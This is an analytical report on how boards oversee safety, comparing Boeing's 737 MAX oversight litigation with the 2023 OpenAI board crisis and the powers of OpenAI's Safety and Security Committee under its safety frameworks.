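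Economists could count the banks' losses. Ellul and Yerramilli had 989 yearly observations of tail risk, all in the same unit, and two financial crises that exposed hidden risks. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, their safety tests change from one model to the next, and the worst outcomes they worry about have not happened. A bank director can ask how much the bank would lose if interest rates rose by two percentage points. At Silicon Valley Bank, the answer to that kind of question depended on an assumption that managers could change, but anyone could later check the assumption against what depositors did. An AI company's directors may have no such check on a claim that a model is safe until the model has caused harm.

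## Boeing before and after it had a board safety committee

Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly forced the aircraft's nose down. Shareholders used their legal right to inspect company records and then sued the directors. Their lawsuit gives an unusually detailed account of what a board heard about safety, and when.

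### What the directors heard before and between the crashes

In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, ruled that the shareholders' main claim against the directors could go ahead. Boeing is incorporated in Delaware, and this court hears disputes about the conduct of Delaware companies' directors. When deciding whether a claim can go ahead, a judge takes the shareholders' detailed allegations as true, so the facts below are allegations that were never proved at trial.

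No committee of Boeing's board was responsible for monitoring aircraft safety. The audit committee oversaw risk in general but concentrated on financial risk, and the yearly compliance reviews it received did not cover aircraft safety. The full board did not set aside regular time to discuss aircraft safety until after the second crash. Boeing's own safety reviews took place below board level, and employees had no established way to bring safety complaints to the directors.

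Managers occasionally mentioned safety to the directors in passing when they reported on production or strategy, and what they said was generally favourable. Some managers had seen warning signs about the 737 MAX but did not pass them on to the board. The court did not accept these occasional reports as a substitute for a system, because managers decided when to make them and what to include. Directors who heard no bad news could not tell whether there was any. Certification of the aircraft by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, was not enough either, since a company can satisfy its regulator while its board pays no attention to safety.

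After the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured the directors that the 737 MAX was safe. The board held its first call about the crash almost four weeks later, and attendance was optional. By then newspapers had reported that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS from airlines and pilots. In February 2019 the directors considered an internal investigation and decided to wait until regulators had finished theirs, unless they changed their minds before then. A second 737 MAX crashed the following month. The court concluded that the first crash was a warning about MCAS, and that the board had ignored the warning and treated the crash largely as a publicity problem.

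The directors disputed this in their *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, saying that the court had seen only a partial record and that they expected the full record to clear them. The case settled before this was resolved.

### The legal duty behind the ruling

The shareholders sued on Boeing's behalf, so any money they won would go to the company. Their claim rested on the duty of oversight, which the Court of Chancery set out in 1996 in a case about Caremark, a health-care company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. Directors can breach this duty by making no real attempt to set up a system that brings them information about serious risks, or by setting one up and then knowingly ignoring its warnings. Either way, they must have acted in bad faith, which means they knew they were not doing their job and were not merely careless.

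Caremark claims rarely succeed, and Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats the description of Caremark as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. It discusses an exception, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in which shareholders sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries after its ice cream caused a fatal listeria outbreak. Food safety was "mission critical" to the company, but managers reported to the board on "operational issues" and could choose whether to include food safety. According to JD Supra, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors' duty of oversight "would be a chimera" if such a discretionary arrangement were enough for a subject so central to the business.

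The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety two years later. In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) place that ruling in a series of product-safety cases in which the court found that independent directors might be personally liable.

When a company's product can kill people, its board takes a legal risk by letting the chief executive decide what the board hears about safety. But neither ruling requires a reporting line that bypasses executives. Delaware law gives directors wide discretion in designing their reporting system, and a board could probably meet its duty by ordering the chief executive to report on safety at every meeting.

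Executives have a similar duty. In January 2023, Laster (2023) held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that corporate officers must make a good-faith effort to set up information systems, and must either deal with warning signs in their own area or report them upward. An officer who receives credible information about lawbreaking elsewhere in the company cannot dismiss it as another department's business. Goodwin (2023) describes this as the first Delaware decision to state expressly that officers owe the duty of oversight. Liability requires bad faith here too, so a head of safety who misjudges a test result would not be liable, but one who knowingly hides it might be. Directors who had no reason to suspect that the officer was failing can say that they relied on the officer in good faith.

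The defendant was David Fairhurst, McDonald's head of human resources. Shareholders alleged that he had ignored complaints of sexual harassment, harassed employees himself and failed to tell the directors about the problem. On March 1, 2023, about five weeks after the first ruling, the court dismissed the claims against the directors, and it later dismissed the claim against Fairhurst. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* explains that the shareholders had not first asked the company's board to bring the case, and a claim of this kind belongs to the company unless its directors cannot judge it impartially. An officer can therefore owe the duty and still avoid a trial if the board prefers not to sue.

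### The settlement and the new reporting lines

Boeing's directors settled in November 2021, and the court approved the agreement in early 2022. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. The families of the dead received none of it, although a separate agreement with the US Department of Justice had already required Boeing to pay more than $2 billion in compensation as well as a criminal penalty.

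The settlement also committed Boeing to changing how it was run, and some of the changes had begun in 2019. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes the results in detail, because shareholders sued again after a later accident and the same judge heard the case. The table compares the arrangements.

| | Before the second crash | From 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for aircraft safety | None | An Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors with relevant expertise |
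| Discussion by the full board | No regular time set aside | At every meeting, at least once every two months |
| Reports from management | Occasional, at managers' discretion | Regular reports on safety risks, incidents, repairs and employees' concerns |
| News of a serious incident | No fixed rule | Within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable |
| Engineers' main reporting line | To the managers of aircraft programmes | To the chief engineer |
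| Safety staff | No reporting line to the board | To the chief engineer and the Aerospace Safety Committee |

In September 2019, Boeing's engineers began reporting to the chief engineer instead of to programme managers. A programme manager has to deliver aircraft on time and within budget, so engineers had been raising problems with the person those problems would inconvenience most. The chief engineer has less reason to mind a delay, but is still an executive who answers to the chief executive, and only the safety staff gained dual reporting.

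Boeing created the post of chief aerospace safety officer in 2021. The officer worked in the engineering division and briefed the full board twice a year. The settlement also required at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and separated the jobs of chief executive and board chair.

The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Topics in its papers included loose debris left inside new aircraft, the share of work that had to be redone, and the use of Speak Up, a confidential channel for employees to report safety concerns. A separate audit committee received a yearly report on the risk of breaking aviation rules.

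### The door-plug accident

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet. The aircraft landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. Spirit AeroSystems, a supplier that made about 70 per cent of each 737 MAX, had delivered the fuselage with faulty rivets. Boeing's workers removed the four bolts that held the panel in place so they could reach the rivets, and nobody put the bolts back. None of the workers there that day had experience opening such a panel. They did not record removing the bolts, and nobody inspected the work before the aircraft left the factory.

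The directors had known a good deal about the conditions that led to the accident. Managers had told them that the workforce was new and inexperienced after the pandemic, and that Spirit's fuselages often needed repairs. Three months before the accident, the board had authorised a $100 million investment in Spirit to help its finances and operations. The directors also knew that workers sometimes certified manufacturing steps incorrectly. In its 2023 report, management told them that this problem had been steady since 2021 and that efforts to fix it had not yet brought meaningful improvement.

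The directors may not have known that Boeing had a particular problem with removed parts. The FAA had taken action over the company's policy on removals many times since 2019. The yearly compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned that the FAA had sent letters of investigation and notices of compliance action, but the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what these were about. The new system may have left out the same kind of detail as the one-line slide in the invented example of the AI model and the power network. A director can do little with the news that the regulator has sent letters without also knowing that they concern missing paperwork for parts that hold an aircraft together.

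The board reacted much faster than it had in 2018. The Aerospace Safety Committee met within a day of the accident and twice more in the following week. Some of its members planned to join an inspection of the factory, which took place on January 18. Boeing paused production there a week later, the day after the FAA capped 737 MAX output at 38 aircraft a month.

An FAA audit of Boeing that ended in March identified 97 alleged breaches of the agency's rules, some of them at Spirit. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, published its final report in June 2025. It blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the rules on removing parts, and described the failures as systemic. These are failures of factory management, and a reporting line to directors would not itself have got the bolts reinstalled.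 But one of a safety committee's jobs is to check whether managers' plans are working, and Boeing's committee had been receiving plans on record-keeping for two years.

### What Boeing's staff understood

In 2020, Congress ordered a review of Boeing's safety culture. A panel of experts from industry and government began work in March 2023, ten months before the accident. The panel studied more than 4,000 pages of company documents and seven surveys, and held over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, contains 27 findings.

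Boeing's written safety procedures followed international and FAA standards, but the panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and everyone else over safety culture. The procedures were complicated and changed constantly, which confused employees, especially across different sites. People at all levels lacked awareness of the measures Boeing used to track safety, and employees had trouble explaining how these measures differed or what they were for. This affects the board too, because directors who receive safety figures rely on the people who collect them to understand what they mean.

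Employees also doubted that they could report problems openly and without punishment. Koenig (2024) reported that they included staff who check the company's aircraft. Some of these staff do the checks on the FAA's behalf but are paid by Boeing. Boeing had reorganised their management to make it harder to interfere with them. The panel thought the new arrangement was better, but found that managers could still retaliate through decisions on salary and on who would be laid off first. A safety officer whose pay depends on the chief executive faces much the same risk.

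In December 2023, management told the Aerospace Safety Committee that employees had made fewer Speak Up reports in 2023 than in 2022. That could mean that employees had fewer problems to report or that they had lost confidence in the channel. The directors couldn't tell which from the number alone, but interviews like the panel's might have helped them find out.

Fortune (2024) reported that by April 2024 Boeing was preparing a 90-day plan to overhaul its safety and quality practices. Management gave the Aerospace Safety Committee a first version at the end of that month, before sending a plan to the FAA.

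### The second ruling, in August 2026

After the door-plug accident, shareholders sued 25 current and former directors and officers. On August 13, 2026, Zurn dismissed the case. The shareholders had cited 95 pages' worth of reports and presentations to the board over three years, and argued that nearly all of them were red flags, meaning warnings that directors must not ignore. Zurn quoted the defendants' reply that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and thought the shareholders' argument would turn thorough reporting into "evidence of disloyalty".

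In Zurn's view, some of the reports described ordinary business risks such as inexperienced staff. Others, such as those on debris and tools, had no proven connection to the accident. The reports on incorrectly certified work described a continuing problem that managers were trying to fix, which made them yellow flags at most. Zurn also rejected the claim that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. Boeing had delayed some targets. In December 2022, when managers rated staffing, quality and suppliers as risks, they had pushed back the date for making 38 aircraft a month from the end of 2022 to mid-2023.

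The ruling favours directors who ask for a lot of information, but it is less reassuring about how they must respond to it. A board can hear for three years that a problem has not improved and still be acting in good faith. Directors must have a reporting system, but the ruling also gives them a reason to prefer vague reports, which expose them to less legal risk than precise ones. Zurn set aside several employees' accounts of retaliation partly because the shareholders had not alleged that the board knew of them.

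In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and colleagues conclude from the ruling that boards should give committees clear mandates, set up escalation channels and record how they follow up problems. Their law firm represented Boeing and the defendants, so they have reason to present the ruling as a reward for good practice. Zurn was deciding whether the directors had acted in bad faith, which is a much easier test for them to pass than whether their oversight worked.

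### How the duty might apply to AI developers

The first part of the duty applies easily to AI developers. If food safety is critical to an ice-cream maker, model safety is very probably critical to a company that sells little besides AI models. If such a company's board had no committee, no regular discussion and no required reports on dangerous capabilities, it would closely resemble Boeing's board in 2018.

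It is much less clear when a test result would count as a red flag. Delaware's courts treat legal risk and business risk differently, and Zurn quotes an earlier ruling that "business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." If no law forbids releasing a model that can sometimes take over a power network, a court could see the release as a business judgement and leave it to the directors. That becomes harder to argue as laws begin to require developers to follow their published safety frameworks, because ignoring a test result could then break the law.

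OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so the interests their directors must balance include those of people the company affects. Delaware law protects directors who strike this balance only if, among other conditions, their decision is informed, and a decision would be hard to call informed if nobody had told them about a serious danger. But the people who might be harmed cannot enforce this duty. Only shareholders can sue over it, and they generally need to hold at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed on a stock exchange. Investors that large may well have wanted the model released. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita argues that independent directors also need a reason to pursue a social goal, and this duty gives them only a weak one.

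A developer may face more legal danger from what it tells the public about its oversight. Boeing's shareholders also sued in federal court in Virginia over allegedly misleading statements about safety, and in December 2024 the court refused to dismiss their claims. Zurn treated those claims as separate because they concern what Boeing disclosed about its oversight, not the oversight itself. An AI company that advertises a direct line from its safety team to its board could face a similar claim if the line does not work as described.

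## OpenAI in 2023: a board that relied on its chief executive for information

OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, and agreed to take him back on November 21. Like Boeing's directors in 2018, they had depended on management for news about safety. They had come to distrust what management told them, as Boeing's directors had not, but they had few ways to check it.

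Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. People on both sides of Altman's dismissal gave sworn depositions in 2025, and jurors saw recordings of several at the trial in spring 2026. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict was on Musk's claims, so it does not settle whether Altman misled the board.

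### A board with one main source

The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and it owed its loyalty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. Three of its six members ran the company: Altman, the president and board chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent and held no shares: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

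One executive, chief technology officer Mira Murati, led research, products and safety, according to OpenAI's (2023) announcement of Sam Altman's dismissal. The independent directors had little regular contact with the people doing the work. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever recalls dealing with Toner and McCauley infrequently in 2023, and seeing McCauley at the office about as often as the board met. In a 2024 interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner described the chief executive as a board's "main conduit to the company".

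New models also had to pass review by a joint Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI set up in 2021 with Microsoft, its investor and partner. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), this group was to review any model that crossed an agreed capability threshold before the model's first release or its use in other products. The group was not a board of directors, and OpenAI's directors heard about at least some of its decisions from Altman.

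### Releases the directors learned about late

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board first, and Toner says the directors learned of it on Twitter. In live coverage of the trial, Robertson and Lopatto (2026) quote her as saying she was "used to the board not being very informed". Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release (*In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but McCauley also cited the launch as one of the reasons for dismissing Altman.

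In the winter of 2022, Altman told directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the joint board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India before the joint board had approved it, and Altman did not tell the directors. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, confirmed at the trial that the model went into use there before the review. She did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but the test meant that one of the two companies behind the review process had not waited for it. McCauley confirmed in her deposition that the directors held Altman's silence against him, but her answer does not show when he learned of the test.

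The testimony is most detailed on GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go to the joint safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, the colleague whose opinion Altman was supposedly passing on, and told the court that Altman's statement was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

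Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. Their expert witness David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who charged $1,500 an hour, thought a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). But he was assuming that the lawyers' account was true. When a lawyer questioned Sutskever, he did not know whether the model had gone through the joint board or whether Altman had wanted it to.

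The directors learned some things by chance. At a dinner, some founders and investors asked D'Angelo how the OpenAI Startup Fund worked. He emailed the board to ask, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned the fund. Toner recounts this in a deposition quoted by Heath (2026) in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*. Altman had been presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. He has said that he did not benefit from the fund.

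At the trial, Altman told the jury "I was not trying to deceive the board" and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Toner had said in 2024 that Altman could always find an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident. Her case against him rests on the number of incidents, so it is hard to prove or refute by examining one of them.

### The memo from inside the company

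In the autumn of 2023, senior executives began talking to the independent directors without Altman. Toner testified that these talks began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns. An independent director, most likely D'Angelo, then asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots, and Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, using a disappearing email. He feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

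For a few weeks, the directors had an improvised, secret reporting line to the board. Altman could not filter what they heard through it, but he also had no chance to respond.

Toner said in 2024 that two executives had come to the directors and backed up their accounts with screenshots and documents. Sutskever's deposition suggests that the two accounts were not independent. Most or all of his screenshots came from Murati, as did his account of what Altman had said about GPT-4 Turbo, which he never checked with Kwon. The memo also claimed that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. In the invented example of a company with two reporting routes, the second route was less useful because one executive was part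 of both. Murati was in that position here, so an error of hers would have reached the directors twice.

Sutskever testified that he had "fully believed" Murati. He has learned nothing since that changed his view, but he now considers second-hand knowledge a reason to investigate further.

Murati testified that Altman was at times deceptive and told different people opposite things, which supports the directors' account of his conduct. But she disagreed with them about what to do. She said she wanted him to remain chief executive and called her criticism "completely management related". According to Toner, the two executives did not think Altman was the right person to lead the company. If Murati was one of them, as the testimony strongly suggests, her account conflicts with Toner's.

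The directors could have checked the claims with Kwon, Lightcap and the joint safety board, but any of those people might have told Altman, and the directors expected him to do everything he could to stop them. They told almost nobody except their lawyers. Sutskever later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

### Why the dismissal lasted four days

The board's announcement said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him without explaining themselves, but they needed employees to stay and investors to accept the decision, and they had prepared neither group for it. Brockman resigned in protest. Murati, whom the directors had just made interim chief executive, pressed them for a fuller justification. Fortune (2023) reported that she then moved to rehire Altman.

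McCauley testified that directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, openly supported Altman, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), and discussed hiring him along with most of OpenAI's staff. In messages that Heath describes, Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their OpenAI shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. An employee who might have hesitated to resign could now expect to do the same job with the same colleagues, and possibly to be paid for their shares. The directors could offer staff only a search for a new chief executive.

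By OpenAI's count, more than 95 per cent of employees asked for Altman's return and the board's resignation. Toner argues that many feared losing their jobs or an upcoming chance to sell shares, and that some feared Altman would retaliate if he won. She has an interest in playing down the figure, but at least one employee's testimony fits her account. Campbell told the jury she signed because she thought the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

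Sutskever changed sides too, because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". He held vested shares worth about $4 billion, though he testified that he had not been worried about losing them. He described a meeting at which executives warned the directors that the company would not survive without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. As he remembers it, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. A director of a nonprofit might reasonably believe that, but the argument had little chance of persuading people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

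In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority over the chief executive but very little real authority. Their theory traces real authority mainly to information, but at OpenAI it also came from the employees' ability to leave together. Verified evidence would not have changed the value of the employees' shares, but it would have given the directors something more persuasive than a single sentence about the chief executive's candour.

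Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor joined as chair, and Larry Summers joined as a director. Altman did not get his seat back until March 2024.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers oversaw an investigation of the dismissal and chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, according to OpenAI (2023). The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI announced the results in March 2024 but released only a summary (OODAloop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster*, 2024).

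WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, that it acted within its discretion, and that its public statement accurately gave its reasons. But it also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. The summary of the findings does not address whether Altman's statements about the GPT-4 enhancements or GPT-4 Turbo were true.

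When Toner made her accusations public in May 2024, Taylor cited the review and the employees' support for Altman but did not respond to her examples. McCauley testified, with some hesitation about the details, that she had doubted whether Taylor could make impartial decisions about Altman, who had earlier proposed him as a director. Without the full report, it is hard to judge whether that concern affected the outcome.

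OpenAI also announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and new board committees. In the announcement, it did not say who would read reports made to the hotline.

### How much of the dispute was about safety

WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". McCauley's deposition seems to conflict with that. A lawyer asked her about six incidents, and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision or added to the board's concerns. They were the GPT-4 enhancements, the India test, the legal advice about GPT-4 Turbo, Altman's slowness to add an AI safety expert to the board, ChatGPT's launch, and a claim that Altman had falsely quoted McCauley as saying that Toner should leave. The lawyer chose the incidents, so the list may not reflect how much weight the directors gave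 to each one.

The two accounts can both be right. The directors worried that they could not rely on what Altman told them about the company's safety checks, but they do not seem to have thought that a particular model was dangerous. Toner denied that a technical advance had frightened them (Fortune, 2024), and she said in December 2023 that Altman's dismissal was about trust and not AI safety (Fortune, 2023).

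The argument over whether to add a safety expert to the board also affected what the board could find out. Before Altman's dismissal, OpenAI considered four safety experts for a seat, including Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Toner testified that Altman helped deadlock the discussion and generally proposed people with commercial start-up experience instead. A specialist might have known what to ask about the joint safety board, but would still have needed someone other than Altman to answer.

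An internal auditor with access to the company's records could have asked the joint board how many enhancements it had approved and asked Kwon what he had advised. The directors would then have had the answers before they voted, and those answers might have cleared Altman on some points. Because they relied on executives for information and had no such check, the directors had to choose between believing Altman and believing his critics.

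It is much less certain that reporting through executives would have failed to deliver a grave warning, because none of the disputed incidents is known to have involved such a warning. A chief executive who doesn't tell the board about a product launch might still tell it about a model that could help someone build a weapon. One company's dispute also can't show how often other chief executives withhold safety findings, especially since this one was partly about a venture fund, office politics and Toner's own published research. Tong's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* describes a later OpenAI plan that sent safety reports to both the executives and the board, and let the board reverse the executives' decisions.

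## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Six months after Altman returned to OpenAI, its board set up a Safety and Security Committee (SSC). At first it could only give advice, and Altman was a member. He left the committee in September 2024, and by February 2025 it had the authority to delay a model's release. But its members are part-time directors who get their reports from the executives whose decisions they review, and OpenAI has not publicly named anyone who works for the committee.

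### From advice to a power to delay

OpenAI announced the committee on May 28, 2024. Altman sat on it with three other directors: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. According to Carrier Management (2024), it would advise the full board on safety and security across OpenAI's projects. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, saw the committee as a step towards OpenAI becoming an ordinary commercial company and expected it to "help streamline product development".

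Altman's membership was awkward because the committee would advise on decisions he had made or would make. Its other members also could not meet as a committee without him, and in 2023 the independent directors had worked hard to talk to staff without him.

In September 2024 OpenAI turned the committee into an independent oversight body, and Altman left it. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency, served with them. By February 2025, OpenAI said the committee had authority to delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved (OpenAI, 2025). The committee therefore had a limited decision right, but OpenAI's description left open who would judge whether a concern had been resolved.

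### The agreements with California and Delaware

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, allowed this in October in return for commitments. California recorded them in a memorandum of understanding and Delaware in a "statement of no objection". Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, counts 20 concessions and quotes the most important ones.

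When OpenAI's directors decide a safety or security issue, they may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance the two. In the hypothetical case of the model that took over an electricity network, OpenAI's directors could not consider the revenue lost by delaying the launch.

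A director might still make a commercial case for a quick release by arguing that it serves the mission, either because a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead or because revenue pays for safety research. Some of these arguments may be right. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the older of its two safety frameworks, already allows for the argument about competitors. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

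The SSC remained a committee of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and not of the company. Under the agreements, the committee oversees the company's "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and releasing models. It can require the company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, to halt a release. It also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions "relating to safety and security".

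The difference between approving and halting a release matters most when nobody acts. If a release needs the committee's approval, executives have to bring the members evidence before the model can go out. If the committee can only halt a release, the model goes out unless the members learn of a problem in time and object. OpenAI has not published the wording of the contract or the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, so outsiders can't tell whether executives must ask before every major release or what counts as an action relating to safety.

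Kolter sits on the Foundation's board, and the agreements give him an observer's seat on the company's board. This makes it harder for executives to give the two boards different accounts, but it does not help if they leave the same information out of both.

The Foundation also appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Removal is its most drastic power, and the events of 2023 showed how badly it can go wrong when employees and investors side with the person removed. Delaying one model for two weeks should be much easier to defend. A committee that can delay a model can act on a doubt before it has lost trust in the chief executive.

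### How a test result reaches the committee

OpenAI last revised the *Preparedness Framework* on April 15, 2025. It covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has a "High" threshold, at which a model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and a "Critical" threshold, at which it creates a new kind of danger. The decision process has six steps.

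1. Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) a "Capabilities Report" with the results and anything that affects how to read them.
2. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is unclear, it can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.
3. For a model that has crossed one, staff write a "Safeguards Report", which sets out how the harm could happen, how well the protections work and how much risk is left.
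4. The SAG recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing the safeguards or the terms of release.
5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
6. The SSC can review the decision and demand reports and information from the leadership. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

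The leadership, which the SAG advises, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them and chooses the chair. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a four-to-two split like the one in the invented example would not settle the matter at OpenAI. The leadership can also decide without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework.

In the three lines model, the SAG would belong to the second line, which is part of management. Its main safeguard is OpenAI's commitment to document the reports the group receives, its decisions and its reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, except for highly sensitive details. The engineer in the invented case could therefore have found out that the five interrupted attempts were missing and reported the omission under the company's policy on raising concerns.

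The framework is much vaguer about how information passes from the leadership to the SSC. The committee "will be given visibility into processes", but the framework does not specify when. If the chief executive rejects a SAG recommendation, the framework does not require anyone to tell the committee. Members can demand the record, but they would first need a reason to suspect a disagreement. The framework also has a fast track for dangers that develop suddenly, in which the SAG chair coordinates with the leadership, but its description does not mention the SSC.

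OpenAI has described the committee's powers differently in different documents, as the table shows.

| Document | What the committee may do |
|---|---|
| Founding announcement, May 2024 | Make recommendations to the board |
| Update on voluntary commitments, February 2025 | Oversee major releases and delay them until safety concerns are resolved |
| *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | See processes, review decisions and demand reports; only the board reverses a decision |
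| Agreements with the attorneys general, October 2025 | Approve the company's actions on safety and security, require safeguards and halt releases |
| *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Receive material changes to that framework "for oversight" |

Not For Private Gain points out that the *Preparedness Framework* is older than the restructuring, so it does not distinguish the Foundation from the company or include the committee's power to halt a release. But it also leaves out the power to delay a release, which OpenAI had described two months earlier. An employee who relied on the framework alone would underestimate what the committee could do.

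### The second framework and the missing update

OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, mainly to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

The newer framework adds a second board to the reporting line. OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU, is responsible for compliance there, and its directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. Both they and the SSC receive material changes to the framework. The SAG, several named executives and the general counsel can propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI must publish an explanation of any material change within 30 days, so outsiders can object even if the directors do not.

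The framework describes an internal plan for detecting, investigating and escalating incidents. Staff notify "appropriate internal teams" and report to the authorities within any legal deadline. The published text sets no deadline for telling the SSC, whereas Boeing's board had a 24-hour rule. The full plan may set a deadline, but OpenAI has published only an outline.

Not For Private Gain calls the new framework "watered-down". The new framework omits the older one's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical level. Under it, OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, whereas the older framework commits the company to work with outside evaluators when a release warrants deeper testing and evaluators are available. The SAG's recommendations inform the decision, but the new framework does not make the group responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards. It also applies mostly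 to OpenAI's released models and covers internal use only to a limited extent. These differences matter because OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking the newer framework, while the stricter promises appear only in the older one.

The criticism is less convincing about the range of harms. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers political and other manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from the older framework in 2025. OpenAI has therefore made itself legally answerable for more kinds of harm, but with fewer specific duties.

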